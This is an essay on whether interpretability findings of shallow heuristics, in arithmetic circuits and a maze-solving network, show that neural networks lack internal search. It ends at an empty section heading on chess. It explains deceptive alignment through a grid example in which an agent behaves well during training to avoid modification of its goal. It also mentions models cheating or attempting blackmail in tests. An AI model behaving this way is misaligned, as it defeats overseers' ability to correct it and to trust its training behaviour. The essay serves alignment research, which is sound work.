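# Selection bias in interpretability evidence that neural networks think in shallow heuristics

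## The argument from interpretability findings to shallow cognition

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it. Nobody writes the rules a network follows. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, until those outputs score well, and researchers try to work out the rules afterwards. Where they have succeeded, they have often found collections of simple rules, each tied to some pattern in the input, and have seldom found a network that compares several courses of action and picks the best. Some people conclude that today's networks contain no goal-directed search, and that networks are therefore less likely than many safety researchers feared to behave well in training so that they can pursue a different goal later. Both conclusions assume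 that the mechanisms researchers have described resemble those that remain unexplained.

### How researchers study a network's insides

Each layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. Researchers first examined these one neuron at a time, looking for one that became active for, say, pictures of dogs. But a recognizable property is often spread over many neurons, so researchers now speak of features, which are directions or units in the network's activity that represent such a property. A circuit is the subset of a network's components, and the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for a particular behavior. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit that Wang and colleagues described in 2023, which identifies the indirect object of a clause. It consists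 of attention heads, the components that move information between words in a language model. After "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", such a circuit makes "Mary" the likely next word.

Researchers find out what information a layer carries by training a probe, a small auxiliary model that predicts some property from the layer's activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens probes to thermometers inserted into the hidden layers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Hu and colleagues point to experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require.

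To test whether a network uses information in its activations, researchers have to intervene on them. In activation patching, they replace an internal activation with one from another run and see whether the output changes accordingly. For example, if the replacement comes from a run with different names in the sentence and the predicted name changes to match, that activation matters to the behavior. Its exact contribution can remain unclear, though. The result may depend on how researchers altered the input and which score they used, and when they disable an attention head, later components can partly compensate.

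A sparse dictionary is an auxiliary model, commonly a sparse autoencoder or transcoder, that approximates a network's activity using a few active features out of many. The approximation is not unique, since two autoencoders trained separately on the same network can learn different individual features, even where the broader regions of activity they pick out match.

### Heuristics, search and deceptive alignment

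A heuristic is a simple, local rule that maps an input pattern to an output without comparing alternatives or evaluating consequences. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, an essay that defends the heuristic picture of neural networks, gives the example of a layer that receives "Michael Jordan" and writes "Professional Basketball Player" into the part of the network's activity that represents occupations. Internal search is computation inside a network that evaluates several candidate actions or outcomes against a criterion and selects among them.

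The distinction matters to AI safety largely because of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Behavior alone does not settle whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. If being an optimizer is a fact about internal structure, interpretability researchers ought to be the ones to establish it, which is why evidence from inside networks seems so relevant here.

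Training searches over possible settings of a network's weights, and it may produce a network that also searches. Hubinger and colleagues use the term mesa-optimizer (*mesa* from the Greek for "below") for a trained network that runs an optimization process with its own objective. They compare this to evolution, which selected both plants and people for reproductive fitness. Plants carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance, but people also plan, and for things other than fitness, as when they decide not to have children. A mesa-optimizer's objective could likewise differ from the one its developers trained it on.

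In deceptive alignment, a model whose goal differs from the training objective behaves well in training because it expects this to serve its own goal. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a three-by-three grid. The training objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and the training algorithm can modify the agent only after each of the first two. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, it gets there only once, because the algorithm then changes its objective to reaching A. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it avoids modification and can go to B in the remaining three. An agent that understands its situation will therefore look perfectly trained until training stops.

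An agent finds that policy by comparing plans and their consequences, which a heuristic does not do. This is why people usually think deceptive alignment needs internal search. Hubinger and colleagues were more careful about this than some who cite them. They assumed that search gives a system a coherent objective, but noted in passing that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

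### The argument and its holders

Set out in steps, the argument from interpretability runs as follows.

1. The circuits that researchers have studied so far are mostly heuristics.
2. Those circuits are representative of the computation in trained networks.
3. So trained networks compute mostly by heuristics.
4. Deceptive alignment needs a mesa-optimizer, which searches internally, so a deceptively aligned network is unlikely.

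Few people defend all four steps in this bare form. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* argues for something close to step 3. It proposes that each layer of a network contains many heuristics, that later layers use their outputs, and that a network generalizes by combining learned heuristics in ways not seen in training. Greater capability would then come from more heuristics and better combinations of them, with no known ceiling. By the essay's standard for success, researchers should be able to break one pass through a network into perhaps a thousand to a million heuristics, discard everything else, and still reproduce the output closely. Its evidence includes a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello, which does so with a large collection of rules. Later findings about arithmetic in language models point the same way. The essay also quotes the safety researcher Rohin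 Shah, who had written some years earlier that systems trained by reinforcement learning looked like "a grab bag of heuristics". Shah expected the heuristics to become more general as systems improved, but still not to divide neatly into an objective, a world model and a search procedure.

A more recent version of the view gets closer to step 4. On this version, a language model is an enormous lookup table whose entries are shallow circuits. No circuit can run for more steps than the network's depth allows, circuits overlap so that the network can store a great many of them, and one circuit's output can be another's input. Proponents say that someone told in 2019 what language models would be able to do by 2026 might well have predicted ruthless optimizers. Instead, they saw that the models of early 2026 tended to try one strategy after another and made little use of what had gone wrong before.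 Even when a model cheated or attempted blackmail in a test, the act looked opportunistic rather than part of a longer plan. If the view is right, each circuit is too small to have much of a goal, and developers with enough computing power could go through the circuits and weaken or delete the bad ones.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect shallow heuristics. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, changes each weight in whatever direction most improves performance on the current examples, whereas evolution tries random changes and keeps those that help over a lifetime. A general-purpose search procedure might help greatly across many situations without being the quickest improvement on any one training example, in which case gradient descent would tend to build local patterns first. Search also seems to need many steps in sequence, and one pass through a language model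 offers a fixed number. However, a model can use attention to read internal states it computed at earlier words, provided they come from lower layers. These states hold far more information than the model's last chosen word, which holds perhaps ten bits, so some people are mistaken when they claim that only that word carries over from one pass to the next. A model that reasons at length in writing can also chain many passes together, and proponents of the lookup-table view admit they have not fully accounted for this.

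Finding heuristics in a network also doesn't show that the network doesn't search. An ordinary chess program consists of simple operations, and it searches. The bag-of-heuristics essay acknowledges that heuristics might implement search or planning, and that any high-level behavior could emerge from them. It adds that almost anything can be decomposed into a large enough bag of heuristics, so the hypothesis risks being consistent with every outcome. The narrower claim that people will be able to understand the decomposition can be false. Hu and colleagues draw a related distinction between knowing what each component contributes and knowing how the contributions fit together. Finding that the parts are simple doesn't establish whether a network searches, because that depends on how their contributions fit together.

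The line between the categories is also not always sharp. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares current networks to a chess grandmaster with one second to move. The grandmaster has no time for an elaborate tree search and relies on rules of thumb, but developed those rules through years of slower analysis with explicit search. A similar network would contain a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like abilities, which a researcher looking only for a clean tree search would miss. *Against LLM Reductionism* argues against describing language models as "just" lookup tables or pattern matchers, citing evidence that they can learn general algorithms and use representations of the world similar to ours.

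Evidence that a network's cognition is shallow would not show that the network is safe, because a large collection of heuristics could do serious damage without any search.

### The streetlight objection

Those who rely on step 2, the claim that the studied circuits are representative, have argued for it less than for the other steps. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* nearly gives it up, saying that the streetlight effect "is certainly contaminating our evidence". The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where looking is easiest. Interpretability researchers recover simple heuristics more easily than complex structures, so they will report many simple heuristics whatever networks are like. The essay's definition of a heuristic makes this bias worse because it requires a heuristic to be interpretable, so a mechanism doesn't count as one until somebody has interpreted it.

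In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper had already called this problem "streetlight interpretability", complaining that much of the field's progress came from projects with cherry-picked models and tasks. Casper had complained earlier that papers rarely explained why they had chosen a task, and that a person could guess the mechanism for the chosen tasks before looking. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, similarly states that research has so far dissected toy models or small fragments of larger ones, and that the findings may not carry over to large networks in real use.

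To avoid hand-picked successes, Casper set two puzzles whose solvers did not choose the network. One network was a small classifier of handwritten digits. Casper had labeled each image by its distance from a reference image, giving one label to images very near or very far and the other to those in between. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved this puzzle and found a coherent mechanism, with detectors and "anti-detectors" for the reference image in the second-to-last layer. The other network was a one-layer transformer trained to sort pairs of numbers into two classes defined by a short program. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network worked but did not recover the program, and argued that nobody could feasibly recover it from the network. The network seemed to label each pair by interpolating from neighboring pairs.

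Casper's conclusion complicates the use people make of the objection. He feared that cherry-picking would persuade people that networks, deep down, run neat programs, when many of them interpolate. In his account, researchers find the tidy algorithms and miss the shapeless pattern-matching, so the published record would overstate how much structured computation networks contain. That is nearly the reverse of the worry about hidden search. The two fit together if the selection favors legible computation, because a short rule is legible, a large mass of interpolation is not, and a search procedure spread over many layers may not be either. Two small puzzles, both of which Casper called completely toy, cannot show which kind of illegible computation is more common.

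A reader of Casper's essay replied that toy problems are cheap and widely accessible, and let researchers isolate one difficulty at a time. They suit young methods that do not yet justify large budgets, and researchers can drop the ones that fail to scale. Casper answered that relying on toy problems, cherry-picked tasks and methods that do not scale had helped keep the field relatively unproductive. Others defend small systems by citing the history of science. Mendel began with peas because their traits were easy to isolate and count. Judah Folkman, whose drugs had cured cancer in laboratory mice, told a reporter that if you were a mouse with cancer, he and his colleagues could probably cure you. In a small network trained on a known function, researchers can sometimes trace the entire computation and compare it with the right answer, which nobody can do with a large language model.

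This is a good defense of studying small networks, but it does not support step 2. Folkman's remark is admirable because it makes a claim only about mice. Inferring from small networks that large ones contain no search is like inferring from results in mice what will happen in human patients.

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, extended the charge to alignment research in general and described how the bias could arise without anyone intending it. Two newcomers each spend a few months on a problem. Alice picks a hard one, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for other work. Bob picks an easier one, gets results, and keeps his motivation and funding. As this happens across a field, most of the people who remain work on tractable problems, whether or not those are the important ones. Wentworth also proposed that people reflexively turn away from a hard problem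 within seconds and find their reasons later. The story of Alice and Bob applies easily to interpretability. A researcher who spends months looking for a search process in a large model and can't interpret what turns up has little to publish, while a colleague who explains a simple rule in a small model has enough for a paper.

Wentworth said he took it as given that most of the field was streetlighting. The essay drew a long and partly hostile discussion. One critic objected that its example treated one research program as clearly hopeless and another as clearly irrelevant, when theoretical worst-case objections had ruled out neither. Another recalled that skeptics had dismissed early language models as shallow pattern matchers that made no progress on real intelligence, and that at the time of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, it was unclear whether the skeptics were right. This critic suggested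 that interpretability might be in the same position. Wentworth largely agreed. He thought most interpretability work was poor, usually in streetlight-like ways, but judged that the selection pressures there "don't seem too bad". He said that with about ten times as long as the world seemed to have, the field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems. The best-known general statement of the streetlight charge therefore comes from someone who only partly applied it to interpretability. In the discussion under *The Field of AI Alignment*, Shah seriously doubted that the first transformative AI systems would be mesa-optimizers in the strong sense, with an explicit goal that could be swapped for another. He was uncertain about the superintelligent systems that might follow.

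### How selection alters the count

A little arithmetic shows how much damage this kind of selection could do. Suppose that a share *p* of the mechanisms in some set of networks are heuristics, and that the rest are search. Let *a* be the probability that researchers successfully describe a given heuristic, and *b* the same probability for a given search mechanism. Of *N* mechanisms in all, researchers will on average describe *paN* heuristics and (1 − *p*)*bN* search mechanisms. The share of heuristics among the mechanisms they have described is therefore

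*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Nobody has measured the real values, but for illustration, if *p* = 0.5, *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.05, then a thousand mechanisms include 500 heuristics, of which researchers describe 200, and 500 search mechanisms, of which they describe 25. Heuristics make up 89% of the described mechanisms (200 of 225), even though the networks contain equal numbers of both.

The same formula is easier to reason with as odds. The odds of heuristics to search among described mechanisms equal the true odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by *a*/*b*, so only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. If *a* and *b* are equal, an observed share of 89% means that networks really are about 89% heuristics. If heuristics are twenty times as easy to describe, the same observation fits networks in which they make up only 29%. The bias can also run the other way. With the values of *a* and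 *b* exchanged in the example, heuristics would be 11% of the published record, which is the direction of bias suggested by Casper's worry about neat programs. These results are tentative because the formula assumes that mechanisms can be counted and fall cleanly into two classes. The grandmaster with one second to move fits neither class very well.

Four features of interpretability research could make *a* larger than *b*. First, researchers can analyze small models more thoroughly, and search may appear mainly in larger ones. Second, a task simple enough to analyze may also be simple enough to solve without search. Third, sparse dictionaries fail to reproduce some of a network's activity, and some of the computation that matters for search could lie in this reconstruction error. Fourth, circuits are often incomplete, and a description that covers part of a behavior may capture the simple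 part. Disabling the indirect-object circuit, for example, hurt performance but left part of the behavior unexplained. A method that misses 90% of both heuristics and search mechanisms leaves their proportions unchanged, so showing that any of these features biases the count requires evidence that it causes researchers to miss search more often than heuristics.

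## Arithmetic in language models: an easy task and three descriptions of it

Addition is probably the best-documented case of language models computing with heuristics. It requires no search, since anyone who knows the rules can work out the answer without weighing alternatives. Three groups of researchers have analyzed the computation and described it differently, as a bag of heuristics, a graph of heuristics and a rotation of numbers around circles. How much addition supports the general claim that neural networks think in shallow heuristics depends on how these descriptions fit together and on why so many researchers chose to study arithmetic.

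### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic with a general algorithm or by recalling memorized answers. They studied the openly available models Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without training them further on arithmetic. Each prompt consisted of a number of up to 300, one of the four basic operators, a second number and an equals sign, each of which was a single token (the unit of text that a language model reads and writes). They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly and whose answer was also a single token.

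The researchers used activation patching to find the circuit. For example, while Llama3-8B processed "226 − 68 =", they replaced one component's output with its output on an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far this moved probability from 158, the right answer, toward 38. The few attention heads that mattered copied the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the network produced the answer. (An MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is the part of each layer that processes one position at a time, using thousands of neurons.) The researchers then replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity across arithmetic prompts. The circuit alone kept 96% of the full model's performance, measured by comparing the right answer's score with the highest score of any token.

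In the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of operands and defined heuristic types from the patterns they recognized. A range neuron responds when an operand or the result lies in some interval, such as 150 to 180. A modulo neuron responds to numbers that leave a certain remainder when divided by a given number, such as even numbers. A pattern neuron responds to particular digits in particular places. Two more types are neurons that respond when the operands are equal and neurons that favor a few unrelated results in division.

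An automatic procedure then sorted the neurons by type. If *k* prompts satisfied a rule, the procedure took the *k* prompts that most activated the neuron and counted a match when the two sets overlapped by more than 60%. For rules about the result, it also used data on which numbers the neuron made more likely. The procedure assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to at least one type.

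The neurons listed for addition in Llama3-8B include several that would respond to 162 + 92. One in layer 16 responds when the second number is between 0 and 100. One in layer 17 responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, as both 162 and 92 do. The numbers whose scores it raises most mostly end in 2, whereas the answer ends in 4, so it presumably supplies information to later layers instead of raising the answer's score directly. A neuron in layer 31 responds when the result is somewhere around 250 to 300, and it most raises the scores of the ten numbers from 250 to 259. If another neuron raised the scores of results ending in 4, it would boost 244, 254 and 264 alike, but of these only 254 would also get a boost from the layer 31 neuron. With many more neurons contributing, 254 gets the highest score. The model writes the highest-scoring number, as it would with any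 token, and no part of it needs to check that 254 is the sum.

Ablation experiments, in which researchers disable components to see what fails, supported this picture. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons that implemented one heuristic, accuracy on the prompts it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and by less on other prompts. The drop was limited partly because several other heuristics also apply to each prompt. The researchers then disabled, for each prompt, neurons whose heuristics applied to its numbers. This reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons with irrelevant heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

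Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama-3 models use a common core of heuristic neurons whether a problem is written as an equation, a word problem or Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one fixed over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. This result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because both runs had the same operands, so the copied activity may already have contained the answer.

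This is good evidence that the neurons matter and that their labels predict when they matter. But the circuits describe only how the models reach correct answers, and in this setting GPT-J got just 23% of its additions right, compared with 97% for Llama3-8B. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that their types reflect what people can recognize. They suggest that the unclassified neurons might belong to the bag too, if people could understand the abstractions these neurons implement. Under that interpretation, the hypothesis risks fitting any result, as the general bag-of-heuristics view does.

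### From a bag to a graph

A neuron can respond to results in the 250s only if something has already combined the two numbers, and a list of heuristics does not explain how that happens. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explained much of this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They used attribution graphs, which diagram the features that influenced one another on a single prompt.

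For 36 + 59, researchers found two parallel pathways. In the coarse pathway, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feed a lookup feature for that pair, which activates a feature for sums near 92. In the fine pathway, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a lookup feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the pathways give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The fine pathway's lookup features amount to a memorized table of one-digit sums.

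A short calculation shows why the model needs this intermediate step. A feature becomes active when the contributions of its inputs add up to more than some threshold. Write *f*(*a*, *b*) = *g*(*a*) + *h*(*b*) for the combined contribution of two operands, adjusted so that the feature is active when *f* is positive. Then

*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4),

because both sides contain the same four terms. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the feature must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the operands. The network first has to detect particular combinations and then pool them.

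The researchers tested the pathways by suppressing features. Without the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the right tens digit but added 9 to 9. Without the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although by the same reasoning it should have answered 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such results.

These features are also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found the lookup feature for 6 and 9 active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume appeared in 1995, which the model can work out by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A feature that looks like a narrow rule on a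 grid of sums can thus be reused in many computations.

Ameisen and colleagues concluded that the "bag of heuristics" was better described as a "graph of heuristics", in which simple features of the input feed more complex features of the output. They still found no single procedure that carried one confident result from start to finish, and almost no features represented the full answer before the last layers.

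### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and proposed that a model represents a number *a* by nine quantities: *a* itself, and the pair

cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)

for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair gives a position on a circle. On the circle with period 10, for example, all numbers with the same last digit share a position. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalized helix.

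They argue that the model adds two numbers by rotating around these circles, a method they call the Clock algorithm. With period 10, each unit is worth 36 degrees, so the number 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, the same position as 180, which gives a last digit of 5. With period 100, each unit is worth 3.6 degrees, and the two angles add up to 342 degrees, or 95. If the model can read the period-100 circle only roughly, the circles with shorter periods can still determine the last digit.

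To test whether models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to GPT-J's activity and then patched in the fitted version instead of the real one. Patching in the real activity raised the right answer's score by 8.34, compared with 7.21 for the helix and 6.13 for a generic nine-dimensional summary of the activity. The generic summary did better than the helix on three of five other numerical tasks, including integer division, so number representation probably involves more than the helix. Further patching suggested that GPT-J's MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for *a* + *b* and that layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

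Kantamneni and Tegmark did not find the rotation itself. They suspect that the models add two angles with the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, but they could not isolate this step. This gap is serious because a model that looked up sums in a memorized table could also represent its results as a helix. A helix for *a* + *b* in the later layers is therefore better evidence of the answer's format than of how the model arrived at it. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock algorithm may be one method among several.

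### One mechanism in different units?

Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and both found that a small share of neurons in the later MLP layers performs most of the computation. But their descriptions, the bag and the helix, sound like opposites, and the two groups draw opposite conclusions. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic without a robust algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark see striking evidence that models learn complex mathematical algorithms from ordinary text.

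Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of unit of analysis. A network that adds by rotating numbers around circles would seem to contain a bag of heuristics if its neurons were sorted one at a time. A neuron that reads a position on the circle with period 5 would respond to numbers with a particular remainder when divided by 5, so the sorting procedure would label it a modulo heuristic. A neuron that reads the circle with period 10 would respond to a particular last digit and look like a pattern heuristic. A neuron that reads the straight line or the largest circle would respond to an interval and look like a range heuristic.

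Researchers have found something like this in small networks trained only on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a one-layer network that adds by rotating points on several circles at once. Each neuron in such a network responds to one frequency, so an accurate catalog of the neurons would still leave out the algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) works out how the neurons' responses combine into one mechanism.

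*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from a full-sized language model, Llama-3.1-8B. To work out which month comes six months after August, for example, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers patched activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model usually answered February. They traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. These neurons fall into separate clusters, each of which computes the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Someone could describe each neuron as a heuristic, but that would omit how the 28 together compute a sum that the model uses for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

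So studying a network neuron by neuron does favor the answer "heuristics". Starting from representations has its own bias, since researchers who fit sines and cosines to a network's activity are likely to describe what they find as circles. The descriptions also don't fully match. The modulo rules that Nikankin and colleagues matched to neurons include divisors such as 7 and 11, for which the helix account has no circle. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as essentially coarse and fine versions of the Clock algorithm, but some of their important features, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, don't fit a description in terms of periods.

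The three accounts probably describe largely the same computation, in which a model works out the sum's rough size and its remainders in parallel and then combines them. It is still unclear whether the model gets the remainders from memorized tables, trigonometry or some mixture of the two. None of the accounts includes anything like internal search.

### Why researchers keep choosing these tasks

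Interpretability researchers often study arithmetic and indirect object identification (the "Mary and John" task). Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included both in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, because they had already been studied extensively. They chose the benchmark's other two tasks, both multiple-choice, because those had not been studied as extensively.

Both of the familiar tasks have one-token answers, so a researcher can look at a single pass through the network and measure success by the score of one word or number. To keep the analysis this simple, Mueller and colleagues used only names that were one token in all the models they tested.

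The inputs are also easy to generate exhaustively. The benchmark's arithmetic task covers every pair of one-digit and two-digit numbers, which gives about 75,000 addition and subtraction questions. By running every possible input, researchers can plot exactly when a neuron responds, as both Nikankin's and Ameisen's groups did. When Ameisen and colleagues tried to label their addition features from examples of ordinary text, they made numerous mistakes, such as mistaking the lookup feature for 6 and 9 for a feature for sums ending in 5. They could correct these mistakes because they could check every case. They remark that the problem must be much worse for features related to refusing requests, where nobody can list all the inputs.

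Finally, researchers need a model that can do the task, and they know small models best. Mueller and colleagues say indirect object identification is popular because even small models do it well. GPT-2 Small, a much-studied model with 117 million weights, scores 92% on that task but 0% on addition, 6% on the simpler multiple-choice task and 3% on grade-school science questions. Arithmetic requires somewhat larger models, and Llama-3.1 8B gets 96% of the additions right.

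These are sensible reasons for choosing a task, but they don't bear on whether the task is typical of what language models do. Mueller and colleagues warn that studying the same tasks repeatedly can lead researchers to improve their methods only on a narrow range of inputs, and that GPT-2 Small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models. Still, the tasks they added for variety also end in a single letter chosen from four options. They describe their work on the science questions as the first causal study of how language models answer them, and among the first interpretability studies of a more realistic benchmark.

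### What addition can show about search

Search helps when a system cannot construct a good answer directly, or when the value of an option depends on what happens afterwards. Neither condition applies to 36 + 59, because a fixed set of rules gives the answer, and the answer is one token, so there are no later steps to plan for. The same is true of indirect object identification, where the model only has to find the name that appears once and copy it.

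A network that searched whenever search was useful would therefore add in much the same way as one that never searched, so finding no search when language models add numbers should barely change our estimate of how likely they are to search on other tasks. Even a method that never missed a search mechanism would find only heuristics and fixed algorithms if researchers applied it only to tasks like these. Evidence from tasks that require planning, such as mazes and chess, is much more informative.

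Defenders of the heuristic picture can reply that arithmetic is still informative, because a better method was available and the models apparently did not learn it. The school method of adding digits and carrying is short and exact, and explanations of it are common in text. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had worked out 36 + 59, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Its internal features showed no sign of this method. If training produces rough rules even when an exact method is so readily available, it seems less likely to produce search, which is presumably harder to learn.

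Nikankin and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals from training step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to the end of training at step 143,000. Heuristics accounted for most of its performance throughout, and the final set of heuristics emerged gradually. The researchers found no signs of a competing mechanism at any stage. They suggest that models may learn simple strategies early and then keep reinforcing them.

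I think the reply has some force, but less than it first appears.

The school method works on one digit at a time, from right to left, but these models read 226 as a single token and have to write the whole answer at once. The exact method was therefore less available to them than it is to a child with pencil and paper. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that split numbers into digits might give different results.

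The models' mistakes also don't show that they lack an algorithm, since a network can carry out an exact method imprecisely. Nikankin and colleagues found that more heuristic neurons applied, on average, to prompts Llama3-8B got wrong than to prompts it got right, but the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. Feucht and colleagues found a clearer case in Llama-3.1-8B, which fails on questions such as which month comes twenty months after October. When they patched the model's activity from such failures into ordinary addition prompts, it produced the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly but then failed to convert the sum, such as 30, into a month.

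More exact arithmetic would also have improved the models' predictions very little. Llama3-8B already gets 97% of additions right, and sums of three-digit numbers are presumably a tiny part of the text it learned to predict. Small networks trained only on modular addition learn the rotation method, so the same kind of training can produce a general algorithm when performance depends on it. Arithmetic is therefore modest evidence that training builds on simple, approximate parts where these are good enough. Search would help a network much more in tasks where such parts fail badly.

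## Networks that play mazes, chess and Sokoban: what was found when search was looked for

Games offer many such tasks. A capture that wins a piece now can lose the game two moves later, and one careless push can make a box-pushing puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have studied three networks in detail. One steers a mouse through mazes, one plays chess and one solves the puzzle game Sokoban. They found the clearest evidence of search in the smallest network.

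### A maze network with several goals

Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward, to train a range of networks to guide a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied what one of these networks did when the cheese could be anywhere. The network has 3.5 million parameters (adjustable weights) and 15 convolutional layers, which compute each point of a grid from a small patch of the grid before it. It has no memory and chooses each step from a picture of the whole maze.

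Sometimes the mouse went to the cheese, and sometimes it went to the top-right corner instead. To find out what made the difference, the researchers examined about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. Three distances helped predict the outcome: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. A simple statistical model that used all three was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would get the cheese.

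The influence of straight-line distance is surprising, because a planner that valued cheese and disliked delay would count the steps to it and ignore how close it looked across a wall. Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023), in an earlier essay also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describe a mouse that detoured four squares for cheese near the corner but would not detour two squares for cheese farther from the corner. Results like these led the researchers to favor what they call shard theory. On this theory, the network's decisions come from a combination of heuristics whose influence varies with the situation, and cheese influences the decisions most in situations that resemble the ones rewarded in training.

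The evidence was weaker for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese than for the other two distances. When the researchers repeated the analysis on another 10,000 runs, leaving that distance out did not reduce accuracy. They also acknowledged that some simple but clever utility function might predict the behavior.

Mini and colleagues then examined the activations halfway through the network, where there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Eleven of these channels visibly tracked the cheese. When they replaced the activity of the eleven channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Setting one of the 32,768 activations at this point to a high value often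 drew the mouse to the matching part of the maze, though less reliably for places far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese drew it more reliably, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

These experiments explain more about where the network tries to go than about how it computes a route. Once some channel has marked a location, the later layers still have to determine which corridor leads there, and Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet deeply understand how those layers used the channels. A network could compute routes by search and still be influenced more by cheese that is close. The findings therefore count against a single fixed objective but leave open whether the network searches for routes.

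Critics of the shard interpretation objected that the network was too weak, or its training too narrow, to support conclusions about more capable agents. One offered an even bet that a stronger algorithm that learns a model of its environment would get the cheese over 90% of the time in the same test. The critic also predicted that a slight change to the training, such as scattering the cheese over 25 random squares, would produce a pure cheese-finder.

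Turner replied that the network was easily strong enough for its task. It reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, as did a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer. Networks trained with cheese in larger regions behaved similarly, and even one trained with a 15-by-15-square region sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese. But Turner thought there was a good chance that scattering the cheese during training would produce a network that sought it more consistently.

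This answers the objection that the network was weak better than the objection that its training was narrow. When the cheese is always at the top right, a mouse can do well by tending to head up and to the right, so training put little pressure on the network to distinguish the cheese from the corner. Turner also thought that a network of this type was very unlikely to learn an explicit path-finding algorithm, because search is awkward to represent in deep convolutional networks. If that is correct, the lack of search here reflects the architecture and is weak evidence about other kinds of network.

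### Look-ahead in a chess network

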